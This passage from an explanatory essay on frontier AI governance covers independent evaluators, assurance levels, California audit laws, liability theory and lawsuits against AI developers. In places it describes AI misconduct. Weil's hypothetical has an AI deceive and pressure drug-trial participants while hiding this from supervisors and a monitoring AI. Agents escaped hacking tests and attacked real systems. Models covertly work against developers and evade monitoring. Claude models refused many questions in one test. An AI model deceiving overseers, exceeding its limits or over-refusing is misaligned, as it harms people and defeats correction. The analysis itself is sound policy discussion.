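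Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding a legal limit, and hundreds of plants to divide among its auditors. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so even a randomly assigned tester would soon be testing the same developer's models again.

### The remedies and the objections to them

| Remedy | What the developer would lose control of | What it could still control |
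|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The tester's income | Access, and the fund itself if developers run it |
| Assigned testers | The choice of tester | How much the tester sees |
| Several testers with equal access | The power to rely on one friendly opinion | Which testers it admits |
| Editorial control for the tester | The wording of the conclusions | The evidence behind them |
| Government testers | The tester's income and editorial decisions | Access, unless a law requires it |
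| Rival developers as testers | The tester's income | Which models the rival sees, and when |

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes that frontier developers finance an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. The Forum is the developers' own association, so developers could still control testers collectively even if no single company did. Insurers could also pay for testing. They lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate reports. Brundage and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend any particular way of paying.

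Assigning testers to companies would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient one, but it needs a large pool of qualified people. If only two groups can run a particular biological test well, choosing between them at random achieves little. A lead auditor could hire specialists for parts of the work, though the same few specialists might end up working on every audit.

Several testers with equal access can check one another, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat, but they also take up more of the company's time and create more opportunities for leaks. They can check one another only if their work overlaps, and the four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November 2026 mostly have different jobs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers, Goodfire helps debug models in training,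 METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce reviews the company's own alignment tests.

Editorial control lets a tester publish conclusions the company dislikes, but a full report could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Letting the tester see the redacted material can reduce this problem. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, it had read the unredacted version, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

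Government testers don't depend on developers for money. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. But governments have their own interests. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration was blocking US developers from giving UK AISI early access to their models, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Governments can also be secretive. By 1 August, the White House had finished a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release, but Semafor reports that only a few people have seen it, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to get it published.

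Rival developers have the skills to test each other's models and don't depend on each other for money. In summer 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. The results were useful, but all the models were already public, so the exchange could not have delayed a release. A company would be much more reluctant to show a competitor its next model. Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, but Curi reports that some people think fierce competition makes this unlikely. Rivals also have a commercial reason to find fault with each other, though they share an interest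 in not alarming lawmakers.

### The evaluators' letter and OpenAI's pilot

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies called for "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside a developer. Evaluators and researchers responded on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people had signed it at first, and later more than 200. They set five conditions:

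- Evaluators should keep full editorial control. No frontier developer should own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
- Each company should admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should be temporary and protect only such things as security, privacy and intellectual property.
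- Companies should not retaliate against unflattering findings, for example by suing, and evaluators should have funding that would survive a dispute.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The signatories would still let a company choose and pay its evaluators. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture seems to break the condition on other business. Several signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from more demand for their work, although others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, are academics.

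OpenAI's pilot meets some of these conditions. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months, and OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right is valuable because it lets readers tell a clean result from an area that nobody was allowed to examine. Transluce has only six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

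Access to employees is more restricted. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If Apollo hears from an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

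The restriction could hide a lot, because employees often know where a company's problems are. A few weeks before the pilot, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they thought the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners but concludes that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

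### AI Assurance Levels

Readers need a way to tell a quick test from a thorough investigation. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusion. These levels differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe only what a tester can see and do.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
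|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; the model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records, staff interviews, some access to the model's internals | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results | Problems in areas nobody sampled; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
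| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, decisions and relevant staff | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections and checks of hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

At the higher levels, auditors examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still give a wrong picture of the overall danger. For example, a developer may protect its public product well but use a riskier model internally, or loosen a filter the week after the auditor leaves. METR's 10-day test of Opus 5.5 resembles AAL-1, and its 11-week study of Anthropic was closer to AAL-2.

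Independence rules also get stricter at higher levels. AAL-2 requires waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. At AAL-4, several independently selected teams would do the audit, probably with government involvement.

The authors recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 if investment began soon. Until then, outside auditors will mostly assume that the company isn't deliberately deceiving them. A company could also advertise an AAL-1 audit to customers who don't know how little it covers.

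Some ordinary auditing rules are hard to apply in such a small industry. Auditors elsewhere often try to get no more than 10% or 15% of their fees from any one client. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least ten clients to stay within 10%, and there may not be that many developers.

### California's rules for auditors

California turned some of these ideas into law on 9 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. From January 2029, AB 1405 will prohibit anyone from selling or conducting a "covered" AI audit in the state without registering, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. An audit is covered if it examines the controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. A voluntary test of whether a model can hack a network would probably not be covered.

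A registered auditor may not accept an assignment if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the company within the past 12 months. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in both directions between auditors and developers, since an auditor who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to judge it leniently now.

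The auditor must report its results, the limits of the audit, any problems and how to fix them, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. It must keep the records for at least ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that the state has recognised. Applicants must show that they know how to assess AI risks and choose suitable methods. Once recognised, they must report every year on their methods, governance and any funding that bears on their independence. The state must publish the detailed criteria by May 2027.

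Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, though a court may consider one if someone sues. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said industry should not simply "grade its own homework". But the developer still chooses the auditor and pays it under a contract, and Bauer-Kahan herself has called such contracts a possible conflict of interest.

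Illinois will go further in one respect from January 2028, when its SB 315 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These developers will no longer be able to avoid criticism by refusing an audit, but they will still commission their own auditors. Matt O'Shaughnessy, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

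## How can liability affect a release before any harm occurs?

Liability makes a company pay for harm and usually leaves it to decide how to avoid paying. A company that must commission an audit, by contrast, can do the minimum the law requires. The company owes no damages on the day of a release, so liability affects the release only if its managers expect to pay them later.

Suppose a company's managers think a model has a 3% chance of causing an accident that would cost the company $2 billion in damages. The expected cost is $60 million. If another month of work on the safeguards would lower the chance to 1%, it would save $40 million in damages on average, so a company that cares only about money should delay the release if the delay costs less than that. Liability can have this effect without any accident or lawsuit, but only if the managers believe that victims would sue and win, that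 the company would really pay, and that their own estimate of the risk is about right.

The relevant law is mostly tort law, which lets people sue for harm that isn't a breach of contract. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that the two sides settle the vast majority of viable claims before a verdict, and that the threat of a long case can itself make a company more careful.

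### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand turned this into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose from a pier with nobody aboard. A company should take a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the loss. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P is the size of the reduction. For the month's delay, P is 2 percentage points and L is $2 billion, so a company that refused a delay costing less than $40 million would be negligent.

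Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. This sounds as if it would produce more care, but in a simple model it doesn't. The economist Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes x for spending on care, p(x) for the chance of an accident and h for the harm. The total cost to society is

x + p(x)h

A strictly liable company bears both parts of this cost, so it chooses the x that minimizes the total. If courts set the standard of reasonable care at that x, a company liable only for negligence chooses it too, because spending less would expose it to damages and it would gain nothing by spending more.

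Under strict liability, a court needs to establish who caused the harm and how large it was. Under negligence, it must also find out what the company did and decide what it should have done, for example whether ten days of outside testing was enough for a particular model. Courts will get some of this wrong, and a company that fears a mistaken verdict may take excessive precautions. A company also has little reason to take precautions that it knows a court can't observe. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008), a later version of the same survey, gives research and development as an example of conduct that is hard to fit into a negligence standard. A company could probably make its models safer by inventing a better way to read their internal activity, but a court is unlikely to find it negligent for not having done so.

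For a release, the most important difference between negligence and strict liability is how much risky activity takes place under each. Shavell (1980) was the first to develop this point, in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Suppose a company could earn $50 million by opening a model to a new group of customers. It would spend $10 million on every precaution a court would require, and an expected $60 million of harm to other people would remain. Under negligence, the company would not have to pay for that harm because it had taken the required precautions, so it would gain $40 million and go ahead. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm and would expect to lose $20 million, so it would not go ahead.

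Law professor Weil points out in the magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts rarely ask whether an activity was reasonable to undertake at all, though in theory they could ask this about an AI release. After a car crash, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. He expects courts in AI cases to examine the tests and filters but not the decision to release.

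Strict liability can make victims careless. A hospital that is sure of full compensation has less reason to keep its computers secure. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which the hospital can't recover its losses if it failed to take reasonable care.

Negligence is the normal rule, and American courts reserve strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. For strict liability to apply, according to Shavell (2018), a court must find that the activity is uncommon and that it is highly dangerous even when people are careful. He thinks requiring the activity to be uncommon is a serious mistake, because it exempts every common danger. Building frontier models is uncommon, though using them isn't. Van der Merwe and his co-authors think AI development could conceivably qualify, but they stress that courts are slow to extend the list and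 usually decline to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects they have already sold. Most frontier models run on computers that the developer owns or rents, so a developer would find it harder than a dynamite manufacturer to argue that the product had left its control.

### Shavell's four factors

A government can also set safety rules in advance and punish companies that break them, whether or not anyone gets hurt. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares such rules with liability on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm in full, whether it would face a suit at all, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that liability suits the typical accident and that major hazards to health or the environment need direct rules, and frontier AI has some features of both.

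One argument for liability is that frontier developers know more about their models than any regulator does. A company that expects to pay for harm can act on this knowledge without waiting for an official to discover it. But outside testers sometimes find jailbreaks that the developer missed, and governments know things about weapons that AI companies don't. Developers also can't measure very rare failures, and an incentive to weigh a risk properly helps less when nobody can say whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in a million.

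Liability is a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility will treat any accident costing more than $100 million as if it cost $100 million, so it may spend too little on safety or build a plant that it shouldn't build. Large technology companies can pay far more than that utility, but a young AI company that spends most of what it raises on computing may have little left to compensate victims.

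Whether victims sue depends on the kind of harm. Someone whose bank password was stolen with a model's help may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and his co-authors point out, and even a victim who learns this has to show which company's model it was. If a scam takes $200 from each of 100,000 people, the total loss is $20 million, but no victim loses enough to justify hiring a lawyer alone. An attack by an AI agent on a large company is easier to trace, because the developer usually has records of what the agent did and the victim can afford experts. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, expects most AI harms to be much easier to trace than harm from climate change, where nobody can link one flood to one company's emissions.

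Administrative cost usually favours liability over inspection, because lawsuits cost money only after someone is hurt, whereas inspectors must be paid every year. But lawsuits are expensive, and Shavell reports estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. Administrative cost probably favours liability less for frontier AI than for ordinary accidents, which involve millions of drivers and shopkeepers. There are few frontier developers to inspect, and an audit costs very little compared with the harm one bad release could do.

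In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell finds that using liability and regulation together is generally best.

### When the company can't pay

An invented example shows how much difference the second and third factors can make. A red team has found nothing wrong with a new model, but there is still a 7% chance that it has a serious flaw. If it does, there is a 10% chance that it will cause $20 billion of harm. The company could pay at most $5 billion, and victims would win in court half the time.

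| | Harm to everyone | What the company expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| If the accident happens | $20 billion | $2.5 billion (half of $5 billion) |
| If the model has the flaw | $2 billion | $250 million |
| On launch day, with a 7% chance of a flaw | $140 million | $17.5 million |

The company therefore expects to pay only one-eighth of the expected harm. Its limited assets reduce its expected payment to a quarter of that harm, and the chance that lawsuits fail halves it again. If the accident would cause $40 billion of harm instead, the expected harm would double to $280 million, but the company's expected payment would stay at $17.5 million.

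The standard way to correct for victims losing some lawsuits is to raise the damages. If a victim wins with probability q, Shavell's formula sets damages at h/q, where h is the harm, so here a court would award $40 billion instead of $20 billion. That would work if the company had $40 billion, but it would go bankrupt under either award.

Suppose the company can buy an outside test that catches 60% of the flaws the red team missed, and would repair any flaw the test found. The test would prevent 60% of the expected harm, or $84 million. The test, repairs and delay would cost $15 million in total, so under Hand's formula the company ought to run it.

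A strictly liable company wouldn't run the $15 million test, because it would reduce the company's expected payment by only 60% of $17.5 million, or $10.5 million. Under negligence the company might well run it, because a careful company owes nothing and would therefore avoid the whole $17.5 million. This is why Shavell thinks inability to pay reduces care less under negligence than under strict liability, and it complicates the case for making AI developers strictly liable. However, this holds only if courts would recognise the test as part of reasonable care. If the test cost $30 million, neither rule would persuade the company to run it, although it would still be well worth the money to everyone else.

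Shavell's remedies include minimum assets, compulsory insurance, direct safety rules and criminal penalties, but the most relevant here is a tax equal to the expected harm. A company with $5 billion can't pay for a $20 billion accident, but it can easily pay $140 million for the risk of one. To set the tax, an official would have to know the 7% and the 10% before the release. Weil thinks this would be hard for AI, because outsiders can't see how much a developer's particular decision adds to the danger. He wants to charge for the risk later, when something has gone wrong on a smaller scale.

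### Weil's proposal

Weil's argument has six steps.

1. Companies that train and release frontier models create risks for people who have no part in the sale.
2. They will give those risks enough weight only if they expect to pay for them.
3. Negligence leaves out the risk that remains after ordinary precautions, so AI developers should be strictly liable.
4. No company could pay for the worst harms, and after some of them there might be no working court to order it to.
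5. Some limited accidents show that the same decision could easily have led to a catastrophe.
6. In those cases courts should therefore add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to cover the catastrophe the company risked.

The third step depends on the claim that plaintiffs can expect little from negligence law. If a developer does the usual red-teaming and evaluations, releases a model, and someone then jailbreaks it to run a huge internet scam, Weil thinks the developer will probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the protections were unlikely to hold. OpenAI later made this kind of choice when it released GPT-5.6 despite UK AISI's jailbreaks. Under strict liability, a company in that position would have to weigh its sales against the harm it still expected.

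Weil also uses the fourth step to answer Anthropic, which told California lawmakers in 2024 that the law should hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes and not enforce rules beforehand. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer would share liability if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed materially to the disaster. Weil replies that best practice may be inadequate for a problem nobody has solved, and that a company that has caused a million deaths can't pay the damages. He told the podcast host Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion.

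To illustrate the last two steps, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. But a system that deceives its supervisors to complete a drug trial might instead have waited and deceived them about something much bigger. If the jury decides that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost is $2 billion, and each participant would receive another $20 million.

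Existing law makes such an award very difficult. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove against an AI developer. Courts also dislike punitive awards that are many times larger than the ordinary damages, and in this example the ratio is 200 to 1. State courts could change the rule on recklessness, but Weil prefers legislation because companies would then know about the liability before the first case reached a verdict.

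### Objections to charging for near misses

Critics can reasonably doubt that a jury could put a number on a catastrophe that didn't happen. In his conversation with Filan, Weil mentions a system that might kill a million people, with a probability of 0.01%, or wipe out humanity, with a probability of one in a million. At $10 million per life, which Filan gives as the rough value US agencies use, the first risk comes to $1 billion and the second to $80 billion, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. Almost the whole award therefore depends on the extinction estimate, for which there is the least evidence. An expert who persuaded the jury that the chance of extinction was one in ten million would cut the award by $72 billion.

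Weil replies that any policy on catastrophic risk depends on such an estimate, including a regulator's decision about how strict to be, and that the jury at least knows how the system failed. He also says the awards needn't be accurate in each case. If juries err equally in both directions, a company that looks ahead will still expect to pay about the right amount. The first reply is persuasive. The second requires juries' errors to balance out, which is a lot to expect when there would be few cases to average over and nobody could check afterward whether the awards had been too high or too low.

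The proposal also works only if there are enough near misses. In the clinical trial, the $2 billion covers the risk of deploying such a system once. If only one in ten equally risky deployments leads to a successful suit, the award would have to be $20 billion to cover the risk of all ten, because the other nine companies pay nothing. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss, and if there are only ten, they can cover one ten times as large. With his figure of $10 billion for insurance, those limits are $10 trillion and $100 billion.

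The incidents of July 2026, in which AI agents got out of hacking tests and attacked real systems, are evidence that warnings do occur. But the scheme does not cover incidents that cause no loss, because a plaintiff with no loss has no ordinary suit to which a court could add punitive damages. UK AISI's incident, for example, caused no harm that the institute could find. Developers might therefore pay almost nothing after the most useful warnings, in which people learn of a danger before it hurts anyone.

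A company could also respond by preventing lawsuits without preventing catastrophes. After the clinical trial case, it might train its models never to deceive patients but leave their general tendency to deceive people unchanged. It would face fewer suits, and the remaining danger would be harder to notice. Weil would address this by making punitive damages depend on how much fixing the cause of the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one. A company would then pay most for accidents that share causes with catastrophes. The principle is right, but the jury would have to estimate another quantity that nobody has measured.

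Liability has the least influence on companies that give little weight to their own bankruptcy. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so once damages are large enough to bankrupt the company, the prospect of a larger award doesn't deter them further. A company that expects to fail anyway if a rival gets ahead has even less reason to hold back. Others may be too optimistic, and Van der Merwe and his co-authors worry that liability would leave the most confident companies releasing the most, whether or not their models were the safest. To address this, Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities, so that an overconfident company would have to convince a more cautious insurer before releasing one.

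### Should tort law come first?

Van der Merwe and his co-authors published their article on the legal site Lawfare in May 2024, and Weil replied there. Both sides think existing tort law is inadequate for frontier AI and that legislatures should improve it. They also accept that tort law does little about election interference or false information, where no particular person has a loss that a court would compensate. But van der Merwe and his co-authors would choose regulation over tort law if they had to, and would use tort law to fill gaps and encourage companies to do more than the rules require. Weil would build the system around liability and use regulation to cover what liability misses.

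They disagree most clearly about innovation. Van der Merwe and his co-authors fear that liability, especially strict liability, would stop some releases that do more good than harm, because a developer pays for the harm but earns only part of the benefit. In the example of the new customers, suppose that other people would gain $50 million from the release without paying for it. The release would then be worth $30 million to society overall, but a strictly liable company would still lose $20 million, so it wouldn't go ahead. Weil thinks the government should pay for such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, rather than subsidise developers by letting them impose risks on strangers. This is sound in theory, but officials would need to know a lot about the benefits to direct subsidies to the right releases.

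Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, give another reason for concern about relying mainly on courts. If judges and juries make mistakes, a company can't predict what it will owe, and the uncertainty alone may discourage it from entering a market or trying something new. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that safety standards set in advance could reduce this risk, with compliance lowering or in some situations removing a company's liability. Weil argues that strict liability would avoid many mistakes, because courts wouldn't have to decide what counts as reasonable care for a frontier model. That is true of ordinary damages, but the punitive damages he proposes would bring the uncertainty back in a more severe form.

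Courts are also slow. Van der Merwe and his co-authors say that years or even decades can pass between filing a claim and a final judgment. A verdict on a model might arrive long after the company had retired it. Weil replies that companies respond to the liability they expect, and that a statute could make that liability clear long before any verdict. His argument for liability as a policy doesn't require judges to develop the rules one lawsuit at a time.

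Weil also objects to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the liability of American nuclear plants and required them to carry insurance up to the cap. Van der Merwe and his co-authors mentioned the act only as an example of lawmakers rewriting liability, but Weil considers it as a possible model. He argues that a cap makes sense if the purpose is to compensate victims, but that it removes the company's reason to prevent the largest accidents. He also thinks regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

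He concludes from this that no rules short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of ability could ensure safety. He may be right, but liability can't ensure safety either, and rules can be useful even if they don't. For example, a required minimum period for outside testing would give testers time to find some flaws they now miss, and a company would have to allow it even if it expected to pay little for any harm. Such rules are most valuable for harms far larger than a company's assets, where liability has the least effect.

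Weil himself thinks several problems call for regulation. He doubts that private companies can protect their models from foign governments' hackers, however large the damages they might owe, and thinks rules and direct government help may be necessary. He also describes an indirect harm for which the developer could not be held liable. If Meta published a powerful model and Chinese developers learned enough from it to catch up, OpenAI might respond by rushing out a dangerous product, and the people harmed by that product would have no plausible claim against Meta.

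Weil's insurance requirement, which he calls "a bit of a hybrid", also comes close to regulation. A developer wouldn't be allowed to release its model unless an insurer agreed to cover the risk or the developer raised enough money to cover it. This is similar to a licence, except that a private insurer would judge the risk and lose money if it was wrong.

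## What can AI developers be sued for today?

In the United States, an AI developer's liability depends mostly on old rules about negligence and defective products, which judges have only begun to apply to chatbots. Since 2024, families and state governments have sued over suicides, delusions, a mass shooting and misleading advertising. None of the main cases had a reported verdict by early December 2026. In the European Union, a new product liability law that takes effect on 9 December 2026 should make some claims easier to prove.

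### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence case, the claimant must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty by taking too little care, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. In a product liability case, the claimant must prove a defect instead of a breach. In both, the claimant must show that each point is more likely true than not.

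| What the claimant must prove | Why it is hard in an AI case |
|---|---|
| Duty | The victim may never have used the product, or someone else may have done the harm |
| Breach (negligence) | There is no settled standard for how much testing or filtering is enough |
| Defect (product liability) | The court must first accept that software is a product, and a model can answer the same question differently each time |
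| Causation | Illness, other people and other sources of information may also have contributed |
| Damage | Courts readily compensate injury and damaged property, but are much more reluctant to compensate purely financial losses |

American courts use two main tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under one, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, the court compares the design's dangers with its benefits, and the claimant usually has to describe a safer design that the company could reasonably have used. A product can also be defective if its warnings are inadequate.

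A case from October 2026 shows how a claimant might describe a safer chatbot. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February after coming off her seizure medicine. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up the 25-day plan she followed, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI's published rules for its models don't let users override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but they give guidance on medical advice a lower priority. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a firm limit and could have built one for prescriptions. The argument is clever because it takes the safer design from OpenAI's own product. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and pointed out that it has since withdrawn the model, GPT-4o.

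### Is a chatbot a product?

In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found few rulings on whether software counts as a product. The most common answer seemed to be that it doesn't unless it is part of a physical object. In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida gave an answer more favourable to claimants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*

Megan Garcia sued the developer of the chatbot app Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on the app, where people chat with simulated celebrities and fictional figures. Garcia alleged that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, and gave its characters human mannerisms that led her son to believe they were real. Google had supplied the computing power and later rehired the founders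 as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Other courts had made similar distinctions. One Florida court treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product when a claimant blamed its design for distracting a driver.

This distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to what a model writes, because the way the developer trained the model influences every sentence. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. If other courts accept this reasoning, most harmful output could lead to a product claim, and the exception for ideas would give developers very little protection.

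She also ruled that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care. Garcia couldn't cite a case in which control over an app had created the kind of duty that a hospital owes to a patient in its custody. But under Florida law, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it has a duty to take precautions, and Garcia alleged that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app. The same reasoning could apply to the release of a frontier model.

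The defendants had asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage a judge must assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. She dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally caused Garcia emotional distress.

Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and said it had not created, designed or managed the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Character Technologies said it cares deeply about its users' safety. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide the case. Other judges may follow Conway's reasoning, but they don't have to. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the possibility that early victories like this one give claimants false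 hope.

### Free speech as a defence

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case because users have a right to receive what its chatbot characters write. It compared these characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected. Its lawyers warned that a ruling against the company could have a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*.

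Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but wrote that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas. She cited Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked in 2024 whether any person makes an expressive choice when a company tells an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and the system decides which posts qualify. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage of the case, which left the issue open. On its page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the free-speech group FIRE criticises her analysis as cursory.

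A developer that uses this defence will find it harder to present the model's words as anyone's expression if it also argues that nobody at the company chose them. If it argues instead that its training expresses the company's views, it helps a claimant who blames the training. It can partly avoid this problem by relying on its users' right to receive information, as Character Technologies did.

### Crimes by users and unpredictable answers

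In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. The accused man had used ChatGPT beforehand, and survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI in federal court. These cases directly test whether a developer must pay when someone uses its model to commit a crime.

OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot's maker isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The claimants have since amended their suits, and OpenAI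 has asked the court to dismiss the new versions too, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* reported on 25 November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

Courts generally don't hold a company liable for someone else's crime if the company couldn't have foreseen it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that AI companies' public warnings about misuse will help claimants. A developer whose safety framework has a chapter on biological weapons can't easily argue that a biological attack was unforeseeable. But foreseeability is a flexible idea, and some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for misuse they could foresee. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ on AI as they do on guns.

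OpenAI's point about factual information is stronger as an argument about causation. If the gunman could have found the same facts with a search engine in a few minutes, the claimants will struggle to prove that ChatGPT made a difference. A claim that the chatbot encouraged him avoids this problem, because a search engine would not have encouraged him.

The law usually requires a company to foresee only the general kind of harm, so a developer could be liable even though it cannot predict every sentence its model will write. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells a model to make money, after which the model hacks into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer intended this, but the developer could still be liable if it took too few precautions against that kind of malfunction. In July 2026, agents attacked real systems during hacking tests, so a developer would now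 find it difficult to argue that nobody could have expected this kind of malfunction.

### The families' cases against OpenAI

The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after his suicide. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months. They also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week to launch the model before a Google announcement. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

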